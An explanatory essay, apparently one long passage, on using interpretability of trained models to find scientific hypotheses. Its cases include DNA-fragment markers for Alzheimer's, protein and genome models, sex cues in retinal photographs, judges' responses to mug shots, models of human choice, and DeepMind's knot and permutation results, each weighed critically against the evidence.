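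Goodfire acknowledges the small samples, the narrow range of people and the possibility that fragment length reflects how the data were collected rather than the disease. It also says that interpretability can reveal which signals drive a model's predictions but not whether those signals are biologically real. The test on a second cohort partly addresses the concern about data collection, since an accident of the first study's procedures would have to recur in the second. However, both cohorts came from Oxford research projects, so they probably differ less from each other than cohorts from different countries would.

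### What the inspection contributed

Goodfire describes the method as "hypothesis triage", a way to decide which of many possible signals to investigate first. This seems the fairest description, because the nine features pointed to fragment length as a kind of measure and suggested some useful size ranges, but the eleven measures in the proxy model came from an ordinary statistical search of the patients' data.

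The researchers could arguably have found the fragment-length signal without Pleiades. Fragment lengths are easy to compute once a laboratory has sequenced the fragments, and when Goodfire ran the same search on all three kinds of measure, fragment length performed best. But the researchers would first have had to think of fragment length, and people who followed the literature on Alzheimer's would probably have begun with methylation. Using a model to choose which hypotheses to test is more valuable when each one needs its own laboratory experiment. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* says that Prima Mente wanted the analysis partly to help decide which hypotheses to test in its laboratory.

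That document is a customer story. Goodfire sells interpretability services, Prima Mente bought them, and employees of both companies carried out the study, so both have a commercial interest in the result. Goodfire's *Uncharted discoveries, unlocked from the models you built*, a page aimed at potential clients, calls the Alzheimer's result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The research post, by contrast, calls the work an early proof of concept. The evidence so far supports a finding about Pleiades, but only a promising hypothesis about Alzheimer's.

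The January post said that validation in larger cohorts was under way, and the customer story promised a publication on experimental tests of the markers. Neither the validation results nor the publication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. A larger source of data may be SANDBOX, a clinical study at 15 UK sites that includes Pleiades, according to the trade publication GEN. GEN also reports that Pleiades has a success rate of 89% in detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, rising to 97% when doctors combine it with protein markers. Those figures concern the model's output, so a hospital could benefit from using Pleiades purely as a tool even if fragment length turned out to be an artifact of how the blood was stored.

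In August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration cleared an Alzheimer's blood test for people as young as 40 who have cognitive symptoms (Thompson, 2026, *FDA approves first Alzheimer's blood test for Americans as young as 40*). It measures forms of amyloid and tau, the two proteins most closely associated with the disease. To be useful in the clinic, a fragment test would have to add something to tests like this one. Even if it didn't, it could be scientifically interesting, for instance by showing which cells die early in the disease and how.

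### Rediscovered biology in genome and protein models

Inspecting a biological model can produce three grades of result. Researchers may find something biologists already knew, which is evidence that the model learned real biology and that the method can find it. They may find a pattern nobody had described, which is a hypothesis. Or they may test that hypothesis in an experiment that could have refuted it. The Pleiades study rediscovered known nucleosome lengths and produced a hypothesis with modest statistical support. Most other work on DNA and protein models has so far only rediscovered known biology.

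Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, learned to predict DNA sequences from organisms across all domains of life. Goodfire and the institute trained a sparse autoencoder on its representations and found features for many things biologists would recognise, such as the boundaries between the parts of a gene that code for protein and the parts that don't. Another feature was active both on viral DNA that had inserted itself into bacterial genomes and on CRISPR spacers, the snippets of viral DNA that bacteria keep as a record of past infections. Biologists already knew of this connection, but nobody had labelled these examples for the model, so it must have learned what they have in common from the sequences alone.

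Goodfire also reports that Evo 2 arranges species along a curved surface that reflects the tree of life. This is an impressive rediscovery, because the model learned from DNA sequences without being given a family tree. Places where its arrangement differs from the accepted tree could suggest hypotheses, but each difference might equally be an error in the model.

In a related project closer to medical use, Goodfire and the Mayo Clinic interpreted a genomics model to predict which genetic variants cause disease. They released predictions for all 4.2 million variants in ClinVar, a public database, and Goodfire reports state-of-the-art accuracy on about 839,000 of them. For variants whose effects doctors don't yet know, each prediction is a hypothesis, and the readable features may help a geneticist decide whether to take it seriously. The project is partly a prediction tool and partly microscope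 AI, since it mainly gives people predictions with explanations attached.

InterPLM, by Elana Simon and James Zou, trained sparse autoencoders on the protein language model ESM-2, much as the Evo 2 project did on a DNA model. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to fill in missing ones. Simon and Zou compared the autoencoders' features with biologists' annotations in protein databases, such as where a protein binds to another molecule. In a single layer, up to 2,548 features matched a known concept, compared with up to 46 individual neurons.

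Some features were also strongly active on proteins that lacked the matching annotation. One responded to the Nudix box, a short pattern shared by a family of enzymes, and was active on a protein whose database entry did not mention it. Simon and Zou suggested that the annotation was missing. This goes beyond rediscovery because it makes a testable claim about that protein, but the Nudix box was already known, and an experienced curator might have filled the same gap. Simon and Zou also found features that matched no existing annotation and had a language model propose descriptions for them. Any new biology is more likely to be in those features, but they are much harder to test.

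ProtoMech, which the AMIR Lab at Georgia Tech presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, traces how features in ESM-2 combine. It trains a replacement model made of sparse features, learned jointly across the layers, and then looks for the small set of features, or circuit, that accounts for a particular behaviour. In the circuit for kinases, a large family of enzymes, early layers detect individual amino acids and later layers combine them into longer patterns. One feature responds to HRD, a sequence of three amino acids that biochemists already knew was part of the site where kinases catalyse reactions.

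The AMIR Lab also used ProtoMech to study mutations in a protein called GB1. A mutation that improves the protein's function switched on an extra feature associated with stability, and one that destroys its function shut down most of the circuit. These changes suggest why ESM-2 treats the mutated proteins differently. The researchers describe them as a mechanistic rationale for what the mutations do, but the real protein might lose its function for a different reason, and a biochemist would have to measure its stability to find out. The AMIR Lab treats discovery as the next step and points out that people can interpret features only as far as current biology allows.

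### Hypotheses that experiments confirmed

The clearest confirmed cases come from smaller models trained to predict the result of a particular experiment. Žiga Avsec, Melanie Weilert and colleagues published one in 2021, in *Base-resolution models of transcription-factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*. Transcription factors are proteins that attach to DNA and switch genes on or off, and each tends to attach to a particular short sequence, called a motif. Avsec and colleagues trained a network, BPNet, to predict from the DNA sequence where four of these proteins attach in mouse stem cells. They then used attribution to see which DNA letters the predictions depended on.

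BPNet's predictions implied that some of the proteins help others attach to DNA, and that this help can be one-way. A motif for the protein Sox2 increased the predicted binding of another protein, Nanog, nearby, while a Nanog motif had little effect on Sox2. Avsec and colleagues ran an experiment that could easily have contradicted these predictions. They used CRISPR, a gene-editing method, to change a few letters in the DNA of living cells. As the model predicted, disrupting a Sox2 motif reduced the binding of Nanog as well as Sox2, while disrupting a Nanog motif left Sox2 binding largely unaffected.

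In 2025, Khyati Dalal and colleagues used the same approach in *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model*. The Hippo pathway is a set of signals that helps control cell growth. Its proteins are much the same in different tissues but switch on different genes, and biologists didn't know how. Dalal and colleagues trained a network on data from mouse stem cells that go on to form the placenta. By interpreting it, they found that motifs for TFAP2C, a protein specific to those cells, strengthen the binding of the pathway's proteins nearby, and that the effect depends on the distance between the motifs. They then supported this rule with laboratory experiments. This is probably the best recent example of researchers extracting a readable rule about cells from a trained model and then confirming it.

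Both studies involved Julia Zeitlinger's laboratory at the Stowers Institute in Missouri, which has since developed a more detailed way of reading such models. Stowers Institute's *A clearer view of what AI learns from DNA* (2026) introduces the method, called PISA (pairwise influence by sequence attribution). Ordinary attribution gives each DNA letter one number for its effect on the whole prediction, while PISA gives a separate number for the letter's effect on the predicted measurement at each position. Researchers can then see how far a motif's influence reaches and in which direction.

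The same map can expose faults in the data. To find out where nucleosomes are, biologists often cut DNA with an enzyme called MNase and see which parts survive. But according to a review by Liu and colleagues, MNase cuts DNA rich in the letters A and T about 30 times faster than DNA rich in G and C. A model trained on such data learns this bias along with the positions of the nucleosomes. With PISA, Zeitlinger's team could recognise the bias as a pattern right next to each cut, train a model to account for it, and look for sequences that influence the nucleosomes themselves. New sequence patterns found this way start out as hypotheses, just as BPNet's did.

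Models such as BPNet are easier to test than Pleiades because they predict the result of a laboratory measurement from a DNA sequence. Researchers can test a pattern found inside one by changing the relevant DNA letters and measuring again. Pleiades and its classifier instead link blood to a diagnosis. Researchers can't shorten the DNA fragments in a person's blood to see whether Alzheimer's follows, and the unusual fragments are more likely to be a result of the disease than a cause. A study of more patients could confirm that the signal is useful for diagnosis. To learn about the disease itself, researchers would need to find out which cells the fragments come from and why their DNA breaks differently, perhaps by comparing blood and brain tissue from the same people. GEN reports that Prima Mente is already collecting both.

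## Medical images and human decisions: predictive patterns that experts had not named

When Goodfire traced the Alzheimer's classifier's scores to a few features, it could identify them because biologists had been measuring DNA fragments for years. Networks trained on photographs sometimes predict things that experts cannot see in the same pictures. If the predictions are accurate, the pictures must contain a pattern that nobody has identified. Similarly, when a network predicts people's decisions better than any theory does, the decisions must contain a pattern that the theories miss.

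### Sex from a photograph of the retina

A fundus photograph shows the back of the eye. Its main landmarks are the blood vessels, the optic disc (the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the fovea, a small pit that gives the sharpest vision. Ophthalmologists study these photographs for signs of disease, but they can't tell whether a photograph comes from a man or a woman.

Neural networks can predict a person's sex and age from photographs of the retina. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors in Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018) trained networks on data from 284,335 patients and tested them on two other groups, of 12,026 and 999 people. The networks predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and age with an average error of 3.26 years.

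Two years later, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that nobody had replicated the result for sex. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) came close to it with a service that builds networks without coding. It used 173,819 photographs from UK Biobank, a large health study, and reached an AUROC of 0.93. On 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, where many patients had eye disease, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%. That is still far better than guessing, so the pattern is not limited to one collection of photographs.

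Korot and colleagues also found some evidence that the pattern involves the fovea. At Moorfields, the network was right about 85.4% of people with a healthy fovea but only 69.4% of people with foveal disease. This evidence is weak because a disease that reaches the fovea often affects the rest of the retina too.

### Fourteen possible cues

Poplin and colleagues made heat maps, which mark the parts of a photograph that most affect the network's prediction. *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the maps highlighted the optic disc in 78% of the sampled photographs and the blood vessels in 71%. But a heat map gives only a location, so it does not show whether the disc matters because of its size, its colour, its shape or the sharpness of its edge.

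Yamashita and colleagues had tried to name the cues without using a network. They measured about 40 properties of the photographs of some 110 young adults and combined the useful ones into a formula with an AUROC of 0.78. According to *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, women's photographs had more green and blue light and a more oval disc, and one artery ran closer to the fovea. Delavari and colleagues object that Yamashita's team did not correct for the number of tests. With 40 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about two would come out positive by chance even if men's and women's eyes were identical. We also do not know whether the networks use any of these properties.

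Delavari and colleagues therefore took their hypotheses from a network. They trained it on 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes, and it reached an AUROC of 0.73 on new photographs from a Vancouver hospital and 0.66 on others from a public collection. They then altered photographs step by step to raise the network's score for "male" or "female". Photographs altered toward "male" gained thick, vessel-like lines and a sharper optic disc, while the disc faded in those altered toward "female". The researchers used these pictures and some heat maps to list 14 specific differences that they could measure in real eyes.

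They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs, and the results include ten significant differences. They took nine of these forward to a final test on another 400 photographs, this time correcting for the number of tests. The final test left out the tenth, the area that vessels cover around the fovea. The effect size in the table is the difference between the male and female averages, divided by the standard deviation.

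| Proposed difference | Effect size, 100 photographs | Effect size, 400 photographs | Verified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More branching points in men's vessels | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| More vessel branches in men | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Darker ring around the disc in men | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Greater total vessel length in men | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| More vessel area in men, upper outer quarter | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
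| Larger optic disc in men | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| More vessel area in men, lower outer quarter | 0.51 | 0.05 | No |
| Larger vessel-free zone at the fovea in women | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
| More vessel area in men, whole photograph | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |

Every effect shrank in the larger set, most by more than two-thirds. This is expected when researchers pick the biggest differences from a small sample, because some of those differences are big by luck. Without the second test, the researchers would have reported four differences that they could not confirm and badly overestimated most of the others.

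Some of the five verified cues have stronger support than others. The published p-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. This is defensible because Delavari and colleagues predicted the directions in advance. Two-sided tests would double the p-values, and only the first three cues in the table would pass. The 400 photographs also came from 297 people, and a person's two eyes tend to be alike, so the p-values understate the uncertainty.

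The dark ring has the best outside support, since it fits the colour difference that Yamashita and colleagues found in other people. But in an earlier version of the study, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), Delavari and colleagues also tested the ring after leaving out eyes with mild abnormalities around the disc. The effect size fell from 0.24 to 0.20 and the p-value rose to 0.053. They plausibly attribute the higher p-value to the smaller sample.

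### How much the named cues explain

Delavari and colleagues did not calculate how much of their network's accuracy the five cues account for, but their effect sizes allow a rough estimate. If a measurement follows a bell curve in both sexes, an effect size of 0.30 corresponds to an AUROC of only 0.58. The five cues in the table would together reach about 0.65 if they were independent, but they are not, because a retina with more branching points almost always has more branches. The best vessel cue and the dark ring alone would give about 0.61.

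By this estimate, the named cues could account for roughly half to two-thirds of the small network's advantage over guessing. They could account for only a quarter to a third of the advantage of the best network, Poplin and colleagues', so most of what that network detects is still unnamed.

These figures also rest on the generous assumption that the network uses the cues. Delavari and colleagues showed that men's and women's eyes differ in these ways, but the network might rely on something else that produced similar pictures. In the earlier version of the study, they reasoned that the network must use the cues because they had got the hypotheses from it, but that doesn't follow. They could check by weighting the test photographs so that each cue is equally common in men and women, and measuring how far the network's AUROC falls.

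People could at least use the cues. Delavari and colleagues showed 26 ophthalmologists pairs of photographs and asked which one came from a man. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time, no better than chance. After about 15 minutes of training, they were right 65.9% of the time, and 31 people with no experience of fundus photographs did about as well, at 66.2%. Because each pair contained one man and one woman, these scores can be compared directly with an AUROC. After training, people scored about as well as the small network, but not as well as the large ones.

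The training was a short presentation on the cues, followed by 50 practice pairs with the right answers. The participants may therefore have learned something from the practice that nobody had named. A control group that practised without hearing about the cues would have shown how much the descriptions helped.

Delavari and colleagues compare the result with a classic study of sexing day-old chicks, a job thought to need years of experience. Once researchers had identified and explained a simple distinguishing feature, beginners did about as well as professionals. Finding the feature may be much harder than learning to use it.

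Other attempts have not produced a consistent list. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, generated altered photographs (the counterfactual inputs described earlier) and showed them to a panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists. The network's "male" score rose when vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina, became more visible, which is the opposite of what earlier research had suggested. The panel suspected that this came from differences between the men and women in this data set, such as pigmentation or eye length. The panel could see some of the other changes in the photographs but could not describe them.

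More recent work has not settled the matter. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* (2026) reports that women have a thinner macula, the area around the fovea, even after adjusting for eye length. It found no difference between the sexes in the density of blood flow there, and earlier studies disagree about this. The blood-flow result neither contradicts nor supports the vessel cues reported by Delavari and colleagues, who counted larger vessels across the whole photograph. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) still describes the features behind the predictions as elusive.

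Researchers use sex as a test case because nearly every medical data set records it and the answer is usually known. Doctors rarely need a photograph to find out a patient's sex, so the method would be more valuable for a disease. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, came closer to that use by asking whether diabetic eye disease looks different in men and women. They chose 2,967 photographs so that the two groups matched in age, ethnicity and severity of disease, which makes a network less likely to tell the sexes apart by one of those factors.

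### What judges respond to in a face

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan studied these decisions in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. They trained a network to predict from the mug shot alone whether the judge would detain the defendant. The mug shot accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in the decisions. This is much less than half of the total variation, because much of what judges decide can't be predicted from the data.

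Race, age and the charge explain part of this, and so do facial traits that psychologists had already studied, such as how trustworthy someone looks. But according to *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), these known factors leave much of the photograph's predictive power unexplained. Ludwig and Mullainathan looked for the rest as follows:

1. They built a generator of realistic synthetic faces and altered each face gradually to raise or lower the network's prediction of detention.
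2. They showed people pairs of faces, one with a higher predicted chance of detention than the other, and asked what was different. Many of the answers had to do with grooming.
3. They had other people rate real mug shots for how well-groomed the defendant looked.
4. They checked whether these ratings predicted judges' decisions in cases they had set aside.

The synthetic faces make comparison easier because two versions of the same face differ mainly in what changes the prediction, without the many mostly irrelevant differences between two real defendants. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes the second step as a use of crowd wisdom, since no single observer has to find the right word.

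Ludwig and Mullainathan then repeated the procedure, changing the faces without changing how well-groomed they looked. This time, people said that the faces differed in how heavy or full they were. Both descriptions held up in the cases set aside, where judges were less likely to jail defendants who looked well-groomed and less likely to jail those with heavy faces. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that experts had not already known about either pattern.

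These findings are about judges, because the network learned from judges' decisions and not from what defendants did before or afterwards. They show that a full face predicts release, but not whether it has any relation to how dangerous the person is. Using such a network to advise judges would also be a mistake, since it would repeat whatever biases it had learned from them.

The distinction matters because people have long claimed to read character from faces, and some researchers have revived the claim with neural networks. *Physiognomy's New Clothes* (2017), by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov, criticised a study that claimed to detect criminals from photographs. The study took its photographs of criminals and non-criminals from different kinds of sources, so a network could tell them apart by clothing or expression. Ludwig and Mullainathan avoid this problem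 because all their photographs are mug shots and they make no claim about criminality. A careless reader could still mistake "heavy-faced defendants are released more often" for a fact about defendants.

A harder objection is that grooming may not be what sways the judges. Someone who looks unkempt in a mug shot may be homeless, ill or dependent on drugs, and the judge may know this from the case file or the hearing. The grooming rating would then predict detention even if the judge ignored the person's appearance. Testing the rating on cases that were set aside guards against chance patterns but not against this problem, because grooming would be correlated with the same circumstances in those cases. An experiment could separate the two explanations, for example by giving judges identical hypothetical files with differently groomed versions of the same face.

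The words people use to describe a pattern may also be slightly wrong. When people call a face "well-groomed", they may be responding to a combination of hair, skin and expression, and only some of these may matter to the network. The test on real mug shots shows that people's judgments of grooming predict decisions, so grooming is a useful hypothesis whether or not it is exactly what the network detected.

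### Gambles that theories of choice get wrong

The judges' case began with a prediction and no theory. Research on choices between gambles has the opposite problem, because it has had theories for centuries. In a typical experiment, people choose between a 50% chance of $2 and a certain $1. The two options are worth the same on average, yet most theories predict that people will prefer one of them. In prospect theory, the best-known psychological account, the value of a gamble is

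V = π(p₁)u(x₁) + π(p₂)u(x₂) + …

where each x is an amount of money and p is its probability. The function u gives how much an amount is worth to the person, and π how much weight the person gives to a probability. Suppose that u is the square root and π leaves probabilities unchanged. The risky option is then worth 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71, and the certain dollar is worth 1, so the person takes the dollar.

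Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles, far more than any earlier experiment. They trained a series of networks with different restrictions to predict these choices. One network could learn any shape for u and π but had to combine them as prospect theory does. The least restricted network could use all the information about both gambles in any way that helped. If lifting a restriction improves the predictions, the restricted network must be missing something about how people choose.

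*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) recounts that the unrestricted network, given the full data set, predicted choices better than every existing theory. The amount of data was crucial, because a flexible network with few examples can easily do worse than a good theory. The comparison suggested that how people treat an amount or a probability in one gamble also depends on the other gamble.

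Peterson and colleagues turned this into a theory that people can read. Their model mixes two versions of u and two of π in proportions that depend on the pair of gambles. It came close to the accuracy of the unrestricted network, and its four curves can be plotted. As with Lemos and colleagues' network for gravity, the researchers could interpret the result because they had decided beforehand which parts of the network would have a meaning.

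Some of the pattern may reflect the experiment rather than people's preferences. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) looked at pairs in which one gamble is clearly better. Peterson's online participants chose the worse gamble surprisingly often, and their choices were closer to 50–50 than those of people in a laboratory. When Thomas and colleagues added random errors to the choices of a network trained on laboratory data, it predicted the online choices better than any other model not trained on them. Inattention probably explains part of what looked like a new fact about how people weigh risks.

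Language models can supply names for such patterns quickly. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) describes training a small model to predict the same choices while writing out its reasoning, then listing the psychological mechanisms that came up repeatedly. The list has more than thirty entries, including both risk-seeking and uncertainty aversion. It also includes delay discounting, the preference for getting money sooner, although the gambles as described to the model involve no delay. With that many labels, one can explain almost any choice after the fact. A label is informative only if it predicts what people will choose in a new case.

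### Using Centaur to correct a theory

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) extended the idea from gambles to experiments across psychology in *Centaur*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Given a description of the experiment and a participant's earlier choices, the resulting model, Centaur, predicts the next choice. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than specialised psychological models did.

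In the version that *Nature* published in 2025, Binz and colleagues used Centaur to improve a much simpler theory. People in the experiment judged which of two products was better, given ratings from four experts who were not equally reliable. The researchers used a language model to generate a rule from the data, which was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. They turned this rule into a formal model, which did reasonably well, but not as well as Centaur.

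Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the rule did not. Suppose the most reliable expert recommends product A, while the two least reliable ones recommend product B. The rule always predicts B because B has more positive ratings, but people sometimes chose A. The rule used the best expert only to break ties, so the researchers replaced it with a model that takes a weighted average of the number of positive ratings and the best expert's recommendation. The new model predicted choices about as well as Centaur and is still simple enough to state in a sentence.

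The researchers could have studied the rule's mistakes without Centaur, but people are inconsistent, and many of the mistakes would have come from human slips that no theory could predict. If a network correctly predicts a choice that the rule got wrong, the choice probably follows a pattern that the rule missed. Economists have used the same idea. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* describes how Fudenberg and Liang (2019) studied simple strategic games by focusing on those where an algorithm predicted people's play correctly and the leading economic model did not.

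Binz and colleagues corrected the rule using Centaur's predictions and did not need to look at its internals, so this is not quite microscope AI. The case is also favourable, because a short rule had a good chance of covering everything that mattered in an experiment that gave people only two products and four ratings to consider.

Most criticism of Centaur concerns a larger claim about human cognition. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Binz and colleagues consider the model a candidate for a unified theory of cognition and take its ability to reproduce behaviour as a sign that its internal workings resemble those of the human mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur proposes no mechanisms of cognition and is at best a step toward a unified model of behaviour. It adds that Centaur would probably do well on any data with statistical regularities, including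 data that did not come from people.

This objection seems right about the larger claim. Accurate predictions don't show that a network works as people do; the orbit-predicting transformers made excellent predictions without using Newton's law. The objection matters less for the study of product ratings, because the proposed mechanism is in the simple model and anyone can test it separately. But Centaur may also predict choices from a participant's habits, such as a tendency to repeat the previous answer. When it correctly predicts a choice that a theory gets wrong, the choice may therefore reflect a habit unrelated to what the theory tries to explain.

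In the studies of retinas, judges and gambles, researchers could infer from the network's accuracy that there was a pattern to find. People then had to name the pattern and test their answer on new data. They succeeded best when it fitted a concept they already had, such as grooming or the advice of a reliable expert. Patterns in the retina have been harder to name. The experts in Lang and colleagues' study sometimes watched a photograph change and could not say what had changed, and much of the difference between men's and women's retinas may likewise be something experts cannot describe.

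## Mathematics: from a pattern in a model to a theorem people understand

Researchers who find a new pattern in eye photographs can only test it on more eyes, and it may not hold for patients at the next hospital. Mathematicians can prove that a pattern holds in every case, including the infinitely many that nobody has computed. A proof settles whether a pattern found with a model is real, but leaves open how much people have understood and how much of that understanding came from the model.

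### A knot's signature and its slope

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, like a tangled piece of string with its ends joined. Two knots count as the same if someone could deform one into the other without cutting it. To tell knots apart, mathematicians use invariants, which are quantities that such deformations leave unchanged. Some invariants are geometric. For example, the space around most knots has a natural curved geometry, called hyperbolic, which gives it a definite volume. Others are algebraic, such as the signature, a whole number connected with the surfaces that a knot bounds in four dimensions. The two kinds come from very different areas of mathematics.

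Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, looked for a connection between them. The team combined researchers at DeepMind with mathematicians from Oxford and Sydney. They trained a small network to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric quantities. On new knots, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and it was never off by more than 2. (The signature of a knot is always even, so an error of 2 means the neighbouring value.)

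They then used gradient attribution to see which inputs affected the predictions most, and three stood out. All three describe a tube around the knot, made as thick as possible without running into itself. Cutting the tube's surface open and laying it flat gives a parallelogram. One side, λ, runs along the knot, and the other, μ, runs around it. If λ lies along the horizontal axis, the three inputs are the length of λ, the horizontal part of μ, called a, and its vertical part, called b.

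The mathematicians thought about these three numbers and combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope = λa / (a² + b²)

The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle, where a and the slope are both zero. When the team plotted the signature against the slope, the points lay close to a straight line, with the signature at about half the slope. One of their examples is a knot with λ ≈ 27.72, a ≈ −1.28 and b ≈ 0.51. Its slope is about −18.6, so half the slope is about −9.3, and its signature is −8.

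| Information used | Model | Correct signatures |
|---|---|---|
| None | Guessing | 25% |
| All the geometric quantities | Network | 78% |
| λ, a and b | Network | About the same |
| Slope only | Straight line | 78% |

A linear function of the slope alone thus predicted as well as the original network, so the slope accounts for all the predictive power the network had found in the geometry. The team did not need to know whether the network computed anything like a slope internally.

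### A false conjecture and its repair

Davies and colleagues first conjectured that the gap between the slope and twice the signature, σ, is never much larger than the volume. In symbols, there should be constants c₁ and c₂ such that

|2σ − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

for every hyperbolic knot. Several large data sets supported this, including one of about 1.7 million knots. It is false. The team suspected that certain unusual knots might break the rule, built about 36,000 of them, and found counterexamples.

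*The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) shows why a knot's volume alone cannot bound the gap between its slope and twice its signature, 2σ. The counterexamples come from giving repeated full twists to three strands of a knot that run in the same direction. In the long run, each twist lowers the slope by 9 and the signature by 4, so 2σ falls by only 8. The gap therefore grows by 1 with every twist, while the volume stays below a fixed limit.

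The corrected theorem is that there is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

|2σ − slope| ≤ c × volume / r³

Here r is the injectivity radius, which is small if the space around the knot contains a very short loop. Repeated twisting creates such a loop, so the new bound becomes looser for the knots that violated the old one. For most knots r is not very small, and the team's experiments suggest that c could be as low as 0.3.

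The proof also shows why the pattern holds. Davies and colleagues construct a surface that has the knot as its edge and whose twisting along that edge is the even whole number closest to the slope. They show that the surface need not be very complicated. An earlier theorem by Gordon and Litherland computes a knot's signature from any surface that has the knot as its edge. Because this surface is fairly simple, the signature must be close to half the slope.

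Topologists who see a very lopsided parallelogram can expect a large signature without using a computer, which is close to the test of understanding that Krenn and colleagues borrowed from philosophy. The theorem also applies when topologists cut out a tube around a knot and glue it back differently, as they often do, using a fraction to describe each way of gluing. The new space is usually hyperbolic as well, and the theorem confines the fractions for the exceptions to an interval around −2σ. For one well-known knot with signature −8, they all lie between 16 and 20. Nobody seems to have noticed this connection before.

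### Erasing the labels from a graph

The Nature paper's second case concerns permutations, the different orders in which one can arrange N items. Any two suitable permutations have a graph called a Bruhat interval, which contains all the permutations between them and links those that differ by swapping two items. They also have a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial, which is important in the mathematical study of symmetry. In the 1980s, George Lusztig and Matthew Dyer independently proposed the combinatorial invariance conjecture, which states that the polynomial depends only on the shape of the graph. If this is true, one could work out the polynomial without knowing which permutation each point represents. Developing intuition for the conjecture is hard because the graphs are huge, with up to 362,880 points for nine items.

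Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict the polynomial's coefficients from the unlabelled graph. Its accuracy ranged from 63% to 98%, depending on the coefficient, and rose to between 95.6% and 99% when they gave it only a part of the graph that earlier work had suggested. They then picked out the 1% of points to which the predictions were most sensitive. Swaps involving the first or last item were surprisingly common among the links between these points, even though the network had never received the labels. The mathematicians had not expected those swaps to matter.

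This observation led them to split each graph into two parts, a hypercube (a cube in any number of dimensions) and a graph for permutations of one fewer item. They proved that a fairly simple formula gives the polynomial from these two parts. *Towards combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* (Blundell, Buesing and colleagues, 2022) gives the details.

The formula does not prove the original conjecture, because the mathematicians proved the formula only for a particular split, and finding that split requires the labels. But in tests on about three million graphs, every split of this type gave the right polynomial. If this always holds, one can use any such split and ignore the labels, and the conjecture follows for permutations.

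Mathematicians were still working on the conjecture in 2026. In January, *Combinatorial invariance for the coefficient of q in Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* (2026) proved the invariance of one coefficient. In May, *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions* (2026) called the hypercube approach "very promising". In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model, including one on the full conjecture. In November, Esposito, Marietti and Paolini (2026) wrote in *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues* that this paper "claims to prove" the conjecture and that a stronger version, which they work on, remains open. Mathematicians got several years of productive research from the network's pattern, but a different AI system may have proved the conjecture.

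### How much the network contributed

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought that the Nature paper considerably overstated the role of deep learning. In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, Davis (2021) divides the knot project into eleven steps and finds machine learning in only two. Those steps established that the signature was predictable and that the prediction depended mostly on three inputs. People chose the dozen candidate inputs, invented the slope, looked for counterexamples and proved the theorem. Davis adds that the problem had only a dozen inputs, three of them relevant, and millions of examples, so it didn't need a network with 200,000 parameters, and conventional statistics would probably have been enough.

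Davis is probably right in this case. A straight line fitted to the raw quantities would have missed part of the pattern, since the slope is not a simple sum of λ, a and b, but more flexible conventional methods should have found it. The straight line in the table worked only because somebody had already thought of the slope. That also supports Davis, because the slope was the hardest part to find and the network did not supply it. DeepMind (2021) gave attribution techniques more credit, writing in its announcement that they had "guided" Marc Lackenby, one of the Oxford mathematicians, to the slope.

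Davis considers the work on permutations much more impressive. A graph with thousands of points is too complicated for ordinary statistics, and the attribution revealed something the mathematicians had not expected. Even so, they needed expert knowledge at nearly every stage, including the design of the network. Davis would also like to know how many versions of the input they tried before one worked, since this would show how much the network helped narrow the search.

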